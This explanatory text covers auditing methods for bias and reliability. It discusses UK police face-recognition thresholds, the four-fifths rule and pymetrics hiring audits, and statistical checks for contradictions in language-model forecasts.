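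### Three ways to count as equitable

The laboratory considers a face search system equitable if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Performance does not vary between groups.
- It varies, but the variation is not statistically significant.
- It varies, but the variation is inconsequential for the people concerned when police use the system.

These three claims are of different kinds, though they are presented as alternatives. The report's own glossary uses only the last to define "equitable", as meaning that differences in outcome are inconsequential. The other two are at best evidence that the differences are inconsequential.

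A small test can meet the "no variation" condition, the strictest-sounding of the three, because it may be too small to produce errors in any group. At a threshold of 0.9, the Cognitec software met this condition for false positives, but the test included only 60 Black women. Its sensitivity at that threshold ranged from 87% to 98% across ethnic groups.

"No significant variation" is the weakest condition because a system can pass it for lack of evidence. The system in the made-up table would pass with 50 volunteers per group and fail with 500. Correcting for multiple tests makes this worse. The correction is meant to stop auditors from reporting gaps that don't exist, but it also makes real gaps harder to detect, so more systems pass this condition.

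The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tests the intended replacement on the same volunteers. At one low threshold, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women. The laboratory compared all six combinations of sex and ethnicity together and found no significant variation (*p* = 0.068). Comparing only those two groups, using the published standard errors, gives a *p*-value of about 0.03, but picking the worst of 15 possible pairs afterwards isn't a fair test either. The same standard errors imply that the test could reliably detect a gap between these two groups only if it was at least about seven percentage points, which is more than the overall false positive rate of 5%. By the rule in KAISEN, the non-significant result therefore cannot show that the groups fare equally.

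In Mansfield's 2023 study, NEC's software falsely matched seven volunteers when it scanned live video at its default threshold of 0.6. Four were Asian, three were Black and none was White. Mansfield judged the imbalance not significant and the system equitable at that setting. White volunteers made up 45% of the test, so if false matches had occurred at random, the chance that none of the seven would be White was about 1.5%. This calculation tests a pattern noticed after the results were known, and Mansfield's test may have weighed the data differently, but the result hardly supports a confident claim of no bias. London's Metropolitan Police made such a claim. Pete Fussey, a professor who had reviewed the force's use of the technology, objected that it rested on "just seven false matches", according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*.

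"No consequential variation" is the right standard, but someone has to decide which differences are consequential. Mansfield used false alert rates to do this for a live system in Wales that checks passers-by against a watchlist of 1,000 people. Even at the lowest threshold tested, each group had less than about one false alert per 30,000 people, so the differences between groups would hardly matter unless a crowd was larger than that. Anyone can challenge this argument by checking it against the size of a real crowd or watchlist.

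The Cognitec report doesn't include such a calculation for the police database, but it does estimate who would appear as wrong candidates if the people in the search pictures had the same demographic mix as people arrested. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9% of the wrong top candidates, although they account for 1% of arrests. The laboratory concludes that who appears in the search pictures can affect the candidates' demographics more than bias in the software does. This is true, but the police can choose the software and the threshold, not who appears on a security camera. Part of the 9% also comes from the test database, where one person in six is a Black woman.

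An auditor can fix the significance condition by reversing the burden of proof. The organisation states in advance the largest gap it would accept, say three points, and the system passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within three points of zero. A small test produces a wide interval and fails, which gives a team that wants to pass a reason to recruit more volunteers. None of the rows in the made-up table would pass.

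### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, over a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey describe the response, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. The next month it reversed the order because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. At the current rate of 25,000 searches a month, that would mean 3,500 searches with a possible match instead of 14,000.

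The police had a serious argument, because a face search may be the only way to identify a violent offender from a picture, and every candidate goes through two human checks before anyone acts. According to the documents, the change badly reduced "operational effectiveness", and forces found that a once effective tactic was now of limited benefit. By November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest resulting from a search of the database.

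But the fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed only about 7% of the correct identifications, whereas the police lost three-quarters of their possible matches. Most of those lost matches may have been wrong. Security camera pictures may also be so much worse than volunteers' portraits that correct matches often score below a high threshold. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but the first supports a high threshold and the second supports a lower one.

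The police could have compared the benefit and harm of the lower threshold by running a sample of past searches at both thresholds. They could then have counted how many of the extra candidates were the right person, how many of the others officers had questioned or investigated, and which groups those people came from. A count of possible matches doesn't allow this comparison, because it gives wrong matches the same weight as right ones.

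The absence of reported wrongful arrests is also weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody knows how many people officers have questioned after a wrong match. Human reviewers, whom the laboratory did not test, have the hardest task when the software is wrong, because a false candidate gets onto the list by closely resembling the person in the picture.

Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell the reporters which threshold the police now use. The Home Office says that at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the test, it did so in 99.0% of searches at 0.8 and 97.4% at 0.85, so the setting is probably 0.8 or a little lower. The Home Office also says that the software is more likely to wrongly list people from some groups only "in a limited set of circumstances". But at 0.8, it returned wrong matches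 in one in ten searches for Black women who were not in the test database.

Upgrading the software was an alternative to changing the threshold. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the tested version dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has updated it several times since. Cognitec says the later versions are more accurate and much less biased. In US government tests, the false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group its software handled worst, fell from 1.9% for a 2018 version to 0.5% for one submitted in 2024. An upgrade might have narrowed the gap while losing fewer leads than a higher threshold would, though the police would have had to test that on their own pictures.

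### The replacement and the regulators

The Home Office instead chose to replace the software with an algorithm from the company Idemia. On the laboratory's volunteers, every correct match scored at least 3,981 and no wrong one scored above 3,051, so any threshold in between gave 100% sensitivity and no false positives. The two companies use different scales, so their thresholds cannot be compared. At lower thresholds, where Idemia's algorithm did produce false positives, the rates still differed less between groups than Cognitec's. When its overall false positive rate was 2.0%, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for White women. Cognitec's rates were 9.9% and 0.1% at an overall rate of 2.7%.

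This is good evidence that Idemia's algorithm is better, but weaker evidence that police can use it without errors. The laboratory found the safe range from the same searches for which it then reported perfect results. A database 106 times as large will contain closer lookalikes, which will raise the highest wrong scores, and blurred pictures will lower the correct scores. The safe range, between 3,051 and 3,981, may disappear in real searches. Police would then face the same choice of threshold as before, though probably with a smaller gap between groups. The Home Office planned an operational test for early 2026, which would need to use real search pictures to show whether the safe range still exists.

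When the results came out in December 2025, regulators objected to the secrecy as much as to the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had heard about the problem only the week before. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The elected commissioners who oversee police forces said that the lack of known harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design", according to DIGIT. The ICO has since audited several forces, examining face searches in Leicestershire, and in August 2026 it was still urging police to follow its recommendations (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*).

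The Home Office had also asked the police inspectorate to examine face searches, and its November 2026 report undermines the argument that human checks make up for the software's flaws. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), drawing on the Guardian's coverage, says that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, not evidence. Some acted on matches without enough further enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on the result. Staff had searched with blurred pictures and pictures showing several faces. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

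That same month the government announced that it would legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor how police use face recognition and to enforce standards. Such a body could have demanded a count of correct and incorrect leads before the police lowered the threshold in 2024, but only if someone had told it about the test, which the ICO learned of 14 months after the police chiefs did.

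## Applying numerical pass marks to hiring tools

American employers have had a numerical threshold for gaps between groups since 1978, whereas Amsterdam and the British police had to set their own. Under the four-fifths rule, an employer divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and treats a result below 0.8, known as the impact ratio, as a warning sign. If a screening tool recommends 60 of 100 White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 45% ÷ 60% = 0.75.

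A low ratio can also be due to chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore count a gap as adverse impact, the American term for a process that disproportionately excludes a group, only if it is also statistically significant. They calculate

z = (difference between the two rates) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)],

where *p* is the selection rate of the two groups taken together and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants. In the example *p* is 52.5% and z is 2.1, just above the usual cutoff of 1.96, so the tool fails both parts of the test. The federal guidelines behind the rule are looser. They allow agencies to act on a ratio above 0.8 if the gap is significant in practice as well as statistically, and to disregard a lower one that rests on very few people.

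### The rule's legal standing

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) adopted jointly with three other federal bodies. The EEOC enforces Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal ban on job discrimination. But the EEOC acknowledges in its regulatory plan (EEOC, 2026) that Title VII lets it write binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Whether a hiring tool's ratio is 0.75 or 0.85 therefore does not determine whether the tool is legal.

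Under Title VII, an applicant who sues must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, the statute's name for adverse impact. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. The impact ratio helps only to show that an impact exists.

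The guidelines may soon be rescinded. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they were unconstitutional. The EEOC planned to rescind them in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, but there was no news of a final rule by early December. The federal government's personnel office had already dropped the guidelines from its rules in July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. None of this changes Title VII, so applicants and state agencies can still sue over a disparate impact.

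### A law that requires the ratio but no pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, forbids employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must calculate a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the results.

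Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.5 has met its duty under the law and can keep using the tool, but it has also given applicants useful evidence for a Title VII lawsuit.

Few employers have published audits. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of Barcelona's public employment agency, cites a survey of 391 employers in New York in which only 5% had posted an audit, and 96% of the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. Five per cent of 391 is about 20 employers, and no whole number of audits out of 20 comes to 96%, so either some employers posted several audits or the percentage counts something else, such as individual ratios. The 96% figure also covers only employers that chose to publish. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, employers have discretion over whether they consider themselves covered by the law. An employer with a low ratio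 therefore has a reason to decide that it isn't covered.

### How pymetrics used the ratio

Pymetrics, the screening company whose paid audit led to the dispute over the term "third-party", required its models to meet the ratio before release. Applicants played twelve online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics had 50 to 100 of the client's best employees play the games, and trained a model to distinguish them from a sample of its other players. It then ran the model on a test group of typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and race.

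The model failed if the lowest group's pass rate was less than 0.8 times the highest group's, with the cutoff at either the 50th or the 70th percentile of scores. Pymetrics retrained the model if it failed, and released no model if no version passed.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues checked this process in the summer of 2020 under a contract with Pymetrics, and reported the results in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). Pymetrics paid their university before seeing the findings and had 30 days to fix any problem before they published it. The auditors kept the right to publish unfavourable results. They received the code from seven completed client projects, but the data from only one.

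The auditors confirmed from the code that pymetrics calculated the ratio correctly for two sexes and five racial categories, and that its models did not use sex or race as an input. They then acted as a dishonest client by feeding manipulated employee data into the training process. Every attempt failed because either the process removed the bias or the test blocked the model.

The process was weaker where it relied on people, because nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the test and uploading a biased model. Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, so releasing a biased model on purpose would have taken two people. The auditors considered this reasonable protection.

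The auditors also examined how pymetrics handled missing data. It replaced each missing value with the median for all players. Groups differed in how much data was missing and in how they played, so the replacements could have distorted the ratio. The auditors repeated the test with other ways of filling the gaps, and the model still passed at cutoffs up to the 80th percentile. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

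Under the agreement, the auditors could not question the choice of the four-fifths rule, and they did not examine combined groups such as Black women. Pymetrics had been interested in combined groups, but regulators did not recognise them, and choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that was not in the regulations might have led to a legal dispute. The auditors also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, or check the company's yearly tests of models already in use.

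The auditors also had no direct way to tell whether the test group resembled the applicants for a given job. A model that passes when tested on 10,000 past players from many industries may fail when tested on applicants to one bank.

### How pooling misleads

An employer that uses a tool for several roles can calculate one ratio for all of them or a separate ratio for each. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions, as in this made-up example.

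| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role 1 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Role 2 | 80 of 400 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both roles | 160 of 500 (32%) | 254 of 500 (50.8%) | 1.59 |

The tool selects women at a lower rate than men in both roles, with a ratio below 0.8 in each. But most women applied for role 1, where the tool selects most applicants, and most men applied for role 2, where it selects few. The pooled figures therefore make men look like the disadvantaged group, with a ratio of 32 ÷ 50.8 = 0.63. An employer that responded by favouring men would widen the real gap. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

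The reweighting used for bedside X-rays also works here. If women had applied for the two roles in the same proportions as men, the tool would have selected 23.2% of them (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 14%), compared with 32% of men, a ratio of 0.73.

A drawback of separate ratios is that each is based on fewer people. In role 1, z is 3.7, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. In role 2, z is only 1.4, even though the ratio is lower, so the two-part test would flag only role 1.

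Pooling the stages of a hiring process can also hide gaps. In the Barcelona study, women made up 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, a ratio of about 0.93. But *Applied and Filtered* also reports a ratio of 0.786 for shortlisting in mid-salary jobs and salary gaps within 15 of 20 sectors, neither of which is visible in the overall hiring figures.

### The pymetrics data, position by position

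Bommasani and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, found the same problem in pymetrics's records. The company gave them data on 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, covering December 2018 to December 2022. It could not edit or block their research.

Across all positions, pymetrics's models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio among these groups is 0.90 (52.5 ÷ 58.3), well above the pass mark. The company's researchers had earlier published a similar result.

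Bommasani and colleagues then applied the two-part test to each position separately, excluding positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. Because they ran hundreds of tests, they used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the positions flagged.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
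| Applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Without the correction, the share of positions rises to 17.6% for Black applicants and 8.5% for Asian applicants. The rows are easy to confuse. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) gives 26% as a share of Black applicants, but the figure is a share of their applications.

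Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the flagged positions, so a shortfall of 11,513 recommendations implies an average gap of about 29 percentage points. If Black applicants had received those recommendations, their pooled rate would have been about 60%, higher than the rate for White applicants. The pooled rates therefore understated the problem even before anyone calculated a ratio from them.

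Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Dunham that the pattern was roughly what would happen if a model over-selected a group for warehouse jobs and under-selected it for finance jobs. The published figures give this explanation only limited support. If Black or Asian applicants had been strongly favoured for many positions, White applicants would often have failed the test, but they failed it in only 0.5% of positions. Much of the masking probably came from averaging severe gaps with mild ones, and from differences in where people applied.

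The results are consistent with the 2020 audit, which established that pymetrics ran its test on its own test group before release. Bommasani and colleagues measured what happened to real applicants. The company had said it retired models that failed on real applicants, but this was one of the procedures the auditors had not checked.

Only 40% of applicants in the study stated their race. The test compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate for that position. The highest of several uncertain rates tends to be too high, so some ratios will look worse than they are. The researchers also did not know whom the employers hired or whether the people recommended were better at the job.

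Even so, the study is a strong reason to calculate ratios by position. Federal guidance already treats each job separately, but New York's official example appears to merge data from different positions and even employers. An employer that relies on its vendor's pooled audit may know very little about the ratios for its own jobs.

### Combined groups

A tool can pass for each sex and each race and still exclude everyone in some combination of them. In an example from Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu's *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), a classifier accepts only Black men and White women. With 100 applicants in each combination, the results are:

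| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The impact ratio is 1 by sex and 1 by race, but 0 for Black women and for White men. The pymetrics audit would have missed this gap because it excluded combined groups, but a Local Law 144 audit would catch it.

Auditors can list every combination of sex and race. Pymetrics's categories produce ten. The list grows quickly with more attributes, because each one can be set to "yes", set to "no" or left out when defining a group. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 3^10 − 1 = 59,048 groups, and twenty define about 3.5 billion.

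Kearns and colleagues replace the list with a search. They score each group by its size multiplied by its gap:

score = share of applicants in the group × |group's selection rate − overall selection rate|.

Each combination in the table scores 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Multiplying out the formula, and setting aside the sign, gives

(share who are in the group and selected) − (share in the group) × (share selected).

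This is the covariance between belonging to the group and being selected, which is zero if membership carries no information about the tool's decisions. The highest-scoring group is therefore the one whose membership best predicts those decisions by this measure. An auditor can look for that group by training a second model to predict the hiring tool's decisions from protected attributes, using only simple rules, such as whether a weighted sum of the attributes exceeds a cutoff.

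Finding the best rule can take an impractical amount of computing. Kearns and colleagues proved that the search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than guessing, even if no rule fits perfectly. Computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve this problem in every case, even for simple kinds of rules. Ordinary learning algorithms often do well in practice, so Kearns and colleagues use them for the search. The auditor can confirm any gap they find by counting, but they may miss a badly treated group.

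The search also helps repair a model. One algorithm finds the group with the worst score, another retrains the classifier with a penalty for that group's gap, and the two steps repeat until no group scores above a chosen limit.

Multiplying each gap by the group's size keeps the search from flagging tiny groups whose rates are mostly noise, but it can also let a tool pass when it rejects everyone in a small group. If a tool selects half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 1% of them, the score is 0.005, which passes under a limit of 0.01. The four-fifths rule would give that group a ratio of zero. An auditor who uses the search should therefore also list small groups that are likely to face discrimination and check their rates directly.

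### For and against a fixed mark

With a fixed pass mark, the imaginary Company X would have had a criterion for deciding whether a six-point gap was acceptable. Outsiders can check whether a company applied such a mark, and Wilson and colleagues attribute much of their audit's success to the fact that pymetrics had already documented practices they could evaluate objectively. Choosing the mark in advance also prevents a company from picking the most flattering measure after it sees the results. Buyers can use the mark to compare vendors, provided that each vendor calculates its ratios for similar jobs and at the same stage of hiring.

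When the pass mark is a ratio of 0.8 between two groups' selection rates, the gap it allows depends on how high those rates are. A tool that selects 1% of one group and 0.7% of another fails, although the gap is only 0.3 percentage points. A tool that selects 99% of one group and 90% of another passes with a ratio of 0.91, although it rejects the second group ten times as often as the first.

The ratio also doesn't measure how well a tool chooses. A lottery would pass in the long run, because it selects every group at the same rate. Under Title VII, an employer may have to show that its tool is related to the job, and a high ratio doesn't show this. An internal team can at least look for an equally effective model with a smaller gap, which Bommasani and colleagues could not do because they could not see how pymetrics developed its models.

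A pass mark can also become a target. If a company keeps retraining a model until it reaches 0.81 in the test group, the result could fall below 0.8 in use if real applicants differ even slightly from that group. Requiring 0.9 before release would be a sensible way to stay above 0.8.

Comparing groups misses some harms, because every group could have a ratio of 1 while the same individuals are rejected from every position they apply for. Of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, its models rejected 4% from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In Bommasani and colleagues' simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

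The Office of Legal Counsel objects instead that pressure to avoid unequal results leads employers to make decisions based on race. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done better. The argument has some force against a company that adjusts a model until its racial ratios are acceptable, which is close to what pymetrics did, but it is weaker against one that investigates a low ratio and removes a requirement unrelated to the job. The Office, however, treats even a neutral change as discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

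Employers therefore face legal risk whether they act on a low ratio or ignore it. The National Law Review advises them to keep analysing their data, but through lawyers so that the results stay confidential. That may protect an employer in court, but it would leave applicants and outside researchers with fewer ratios to examine.

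## Testing a language model's forecasts for contradictions

Auditors can find errors in a language model's forecasts before anyone knows what will happen, just as they can calculate an impact ratio for a hiring tool without knowing which applicants would have done the job well. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that women will hold more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance that they won't. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%, so at least one of them is wrong, although nobody can yet tell which.

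Checking a language model's forecasts for contradictions doesn't require knowing any outcomes. The alternative is to test the model on past questions, but Paleka et al. (2026) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that such tests are hard to trust because information from after the forecast date can leak into them. The studies below are research rather than internal audits, but an internal team could run the same checks just by sending questions to its own model.

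### The main checks

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants. They scored each consistency violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. Both models are long out of date, but later studies still use most of the paper's checks.

| Check | What must hold | Question sets | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
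|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 1 | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | Four versions of a question get the same probability | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | A total, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, never falls | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(B) × P(A if B) | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

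GPT-4 seems to do far worse on conditional probabilities than on anything else, but part of the gap comes from the scoring. A negation pair counts as a strong violation when its sum is more than 0.2 away from 1. The conditional score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so it exceeds 0.2 when the products differ by just over 0.04.

Another common check compares the forecasts for an event and for something it implies. A candidate who wins by at least five points also wins by at least one, so the larger win can't be more likely than the smaller one. This check is easier to pass than the negation check because it only requires the two forecasts to be in the right order. A model that gives 10% and 70% passes even if the true chances are 40% and 45%.

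### Scoring a contradiction by a sure gain

Auditors need a common unit to compare different kinds of contradiction. One option is the money a bettor could make if the model had to trade at its own probabilities. In the Senate example, the bettor sells the model a bet on a female majority for 0.60 and a bet against it for 0.50, collecting 1.10. The bettor then has to pay out 1.00 on exactly one of the bets, and so gains 0.10 whatever happens. If the probabilities had added up to less than 1, the bettor would have bought both bets instead.

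Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of forecasts allows no sure gain exactly when some probability distribution fits them all. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, therefore score a set of forecasts by the largest sure gain per unit staked. Staking half a unit on each Senate bet gives a sure gain of 0.05. Lowering each forecast by the same amount, from 0.60 to 0.55 and from 0.50 to 0.45, removes the contradiction, and any other correction must also change at least one forecast by 0.05 or more.

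The same method works for larger sets of forecasts. In one of the paper's examples, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of a stock's return, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The combined forecast is 0.0334 higher than the sum of the other two, so a bettor who spreads one unit over the three bets gains a third of that, about 0.011.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a sure gain that depends on logarithms. Let *F* be the forecast for an event and *G* the forecast for its negation. A bettor replaces them with *p* and 1 − *p*, and gains

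ln[*p*² / (*F*(1 − *G*))] if the event happens, and

ln[(1 − *p*)² / ((1 − *F*)*G*)] if it doesn't.

The best guarantee comes from choosing *p* so that the two gains are equal, which gives

score = −2 ln[√(*F*(1 − *G*)) + √((1 − *F*)*G*)].

Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 score about 0.01, and Paleka and colleagues count any score of 0.01 or higher as a failure. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are also ten points off a total of 1, but they score 0.057. They put the chance of the event not happening at either 11% or 1%, which is a much larger relative disagreement.

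By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of negation checks, 56% of rewording checks and 27% of consequence checks on questions from two forecasting websites. On questions based on news articles, its failure rates were 52%, 53% and 18%, respectively.

### Results for newer models

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models from 2025 and 2026. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in one of four ranges, or in some combination of them. They asked 14 of these questions for each of 100 pairs of stock and date, using a separate session for each question, as if it came from a different user.

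The average sure gain ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. To remove the contradictions, an auditor would have to change some of GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts by an average of 0.2 percentage points and some of Mistral Small 3.2's by an average of 20 percentage points.

GPT-OSS-120B's good result worsened when the researchers added irrelevant remarks to the question. Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" or a remark about having had coffee significantly increased its contradictions, and the worst remarks increased them about tenfold. An audit that uses only questions without such remarks may therefore miss most of the contradictions that users would encounter.

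Asking a model related questions together reduces contradictions. When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions at once, its contradictions almost disappeared. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also asked models about all the outcomes of an event in one prompt, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to about 1 in more than 99% of events. The prompt also included market prices, which the models could have used as a guide. Neither result is strong evidence of how consistent a model's forecasts are when users ask one question at a time.

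The size of the measured contradiction also depends on how an auditor reads the probability. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B had a negation violation of 0.293 when the researchers took the probability from the model's first token (the first piece of text it generates) and 0.122 when the model stated the probability in words. An internal team should use whichever method its product uses.

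In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions from May to July 2026. Another model wrote related questions for each one, including negations. The probabilities of a question and its negation should sum to 1, but the average squared difference from 1 was 0.047. The sums were therefore typically off by about 22 percentage points (the square root of 0.047), which shows that newer models with access to the news can still contradict themselves badly.

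### Separating contradictions from random variation

Some of these errors arise because a model can give different answers to the same question. If it answers 55% on average but anywhere from 45% to 65% on a given run, its forecasts for an event and its negation will often not sum to 100%, even if their averages do.

Auditors can separate the two causes by asking each question several times in new sessions and averaging the answers. If the runs are independent, the average squared error after *k* runs is

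*S* + *V*/*k*,

where *S* comes from stable contradictions and *V* from random variation. More runs shrink only the random part. Yuan and colleagues published the errors for one run and for the mean of ten, which is enough to solve for both unknowns.

| | One run | Mean of ten runs | Stable part (*S*) | Random part (*V*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.047 | 0.011 | 0.007 (15%) | 0.040 (85%) |
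| Three or more exclusive outcomes | 0.224 | 0.176 | 0.171 (76%) | 0.053 (24%) |

Most of GPT-5.1's negation error was therefore random, but most of its error on sets of exclusive outcomes was not. Other models vary much less. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five runs for 95% of questions, so averaging its answers barely helped. When Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times instead of rewording it, random variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

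The same approach can test a single pair. Suppose the answers average 0.60 for an event and 0.50 for its negation, and each has a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs. With one run of each, the standard error of the sum is 0.08 × √2 = 0.11, so an excess of 0.10 could easily be chance. With ten runs of each, the standard error falls to 0.036 and the excess is 2.8 standard errors, which is good evidence of a stable contradiction.

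Random contradictions still matter to someone who asks once and acts on the answer. An audit should report the contradiction rate for single runs, which measures what users experience, and the rate after averaging, which helps developers decide what to fix. If most of the error is random, the product could average several runs.

### Comparing subgroups and languages

An auditor can compare contradiction rates between topics, countries or languages much like error rates. If a model contradicts itself on 30 of 200 questions about Europe and 50 of 200 about Africa, the gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 18. Each 200 should count only original questions, not their variants, just as several photographs of one volunteer count as one person. The auditor should also draw the questions at random, because searching harder for contradictions in one group would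 inflate its rate.

The result may depend on which check is used. Yuan and colleagues report GPT-5.1's errors separately for prediction-market questions and for questions based on datasets, such as economic statistics and share prices.

| Average violation | Market questions | Dataset questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation (squared error) | 0.077 | 0.016 |
| Three or more exclusive outcomes (squared error) | 0.120 | 0.328 |
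| Events in the wrong order (size of violation) | 0.020 | 0.017 |

Market questions look almost five times as bad as dataset questions on negation, but dataset questions look nearly three times as bad on exclusive outcomes. A single combined score would hide this reversal. The logarithmic score could also create a gap between topics, because it penalises a ten-point mismatch more heavily when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. A topic with many rare events would then look worse even if its mismatches were the same size.

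Comparisons between languages are scarcer, because most research on consistency has used English, according to the survey *Consistency in Language Models* (2025). *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) made such a comparison, but for votes rather than forecasts. It asked eight models how they would vote on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the questions, while a Mistral model did so on only 50.0%.

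The Mistral model voted yes on 17% of questions in German and 82% in Romansh. But it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, and counting those refusals as "no" would lower the Romansh yes rate to about 48%. An audit should therefore report refusals separately for each language.

After a correction for multiple tests, only the Mistral and Llama models had significant differences between languages. The test used, McNemar's, compares how many answers switch from no to yes with how many switch from yes to no. A model can therefore change many of its answers between languages without a significant difference, if it switches about equally often in both directions.

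An auditor needs to ask the same questions twice in one language to measure how much of the disagreement between languages comes from the change of language. If two German runs disagree on 12% of questions, and a German and a Romansh run disagree on 20%, the change of language accounts for about 8 percentage points.

Bad translations can also look like contradictions, so someone should check a sample. Yuan and colleagues used a model to screen their related questions, then reviewed 50 approved sets of each type themselves and found no errors. By the 3/*n* rule used for the face searches, up to about 6% of the sets of each type could still be faulty. That error rate could explain every failure of a model that fails one check in twenty, but only a small share of the failures of a model that fails half.

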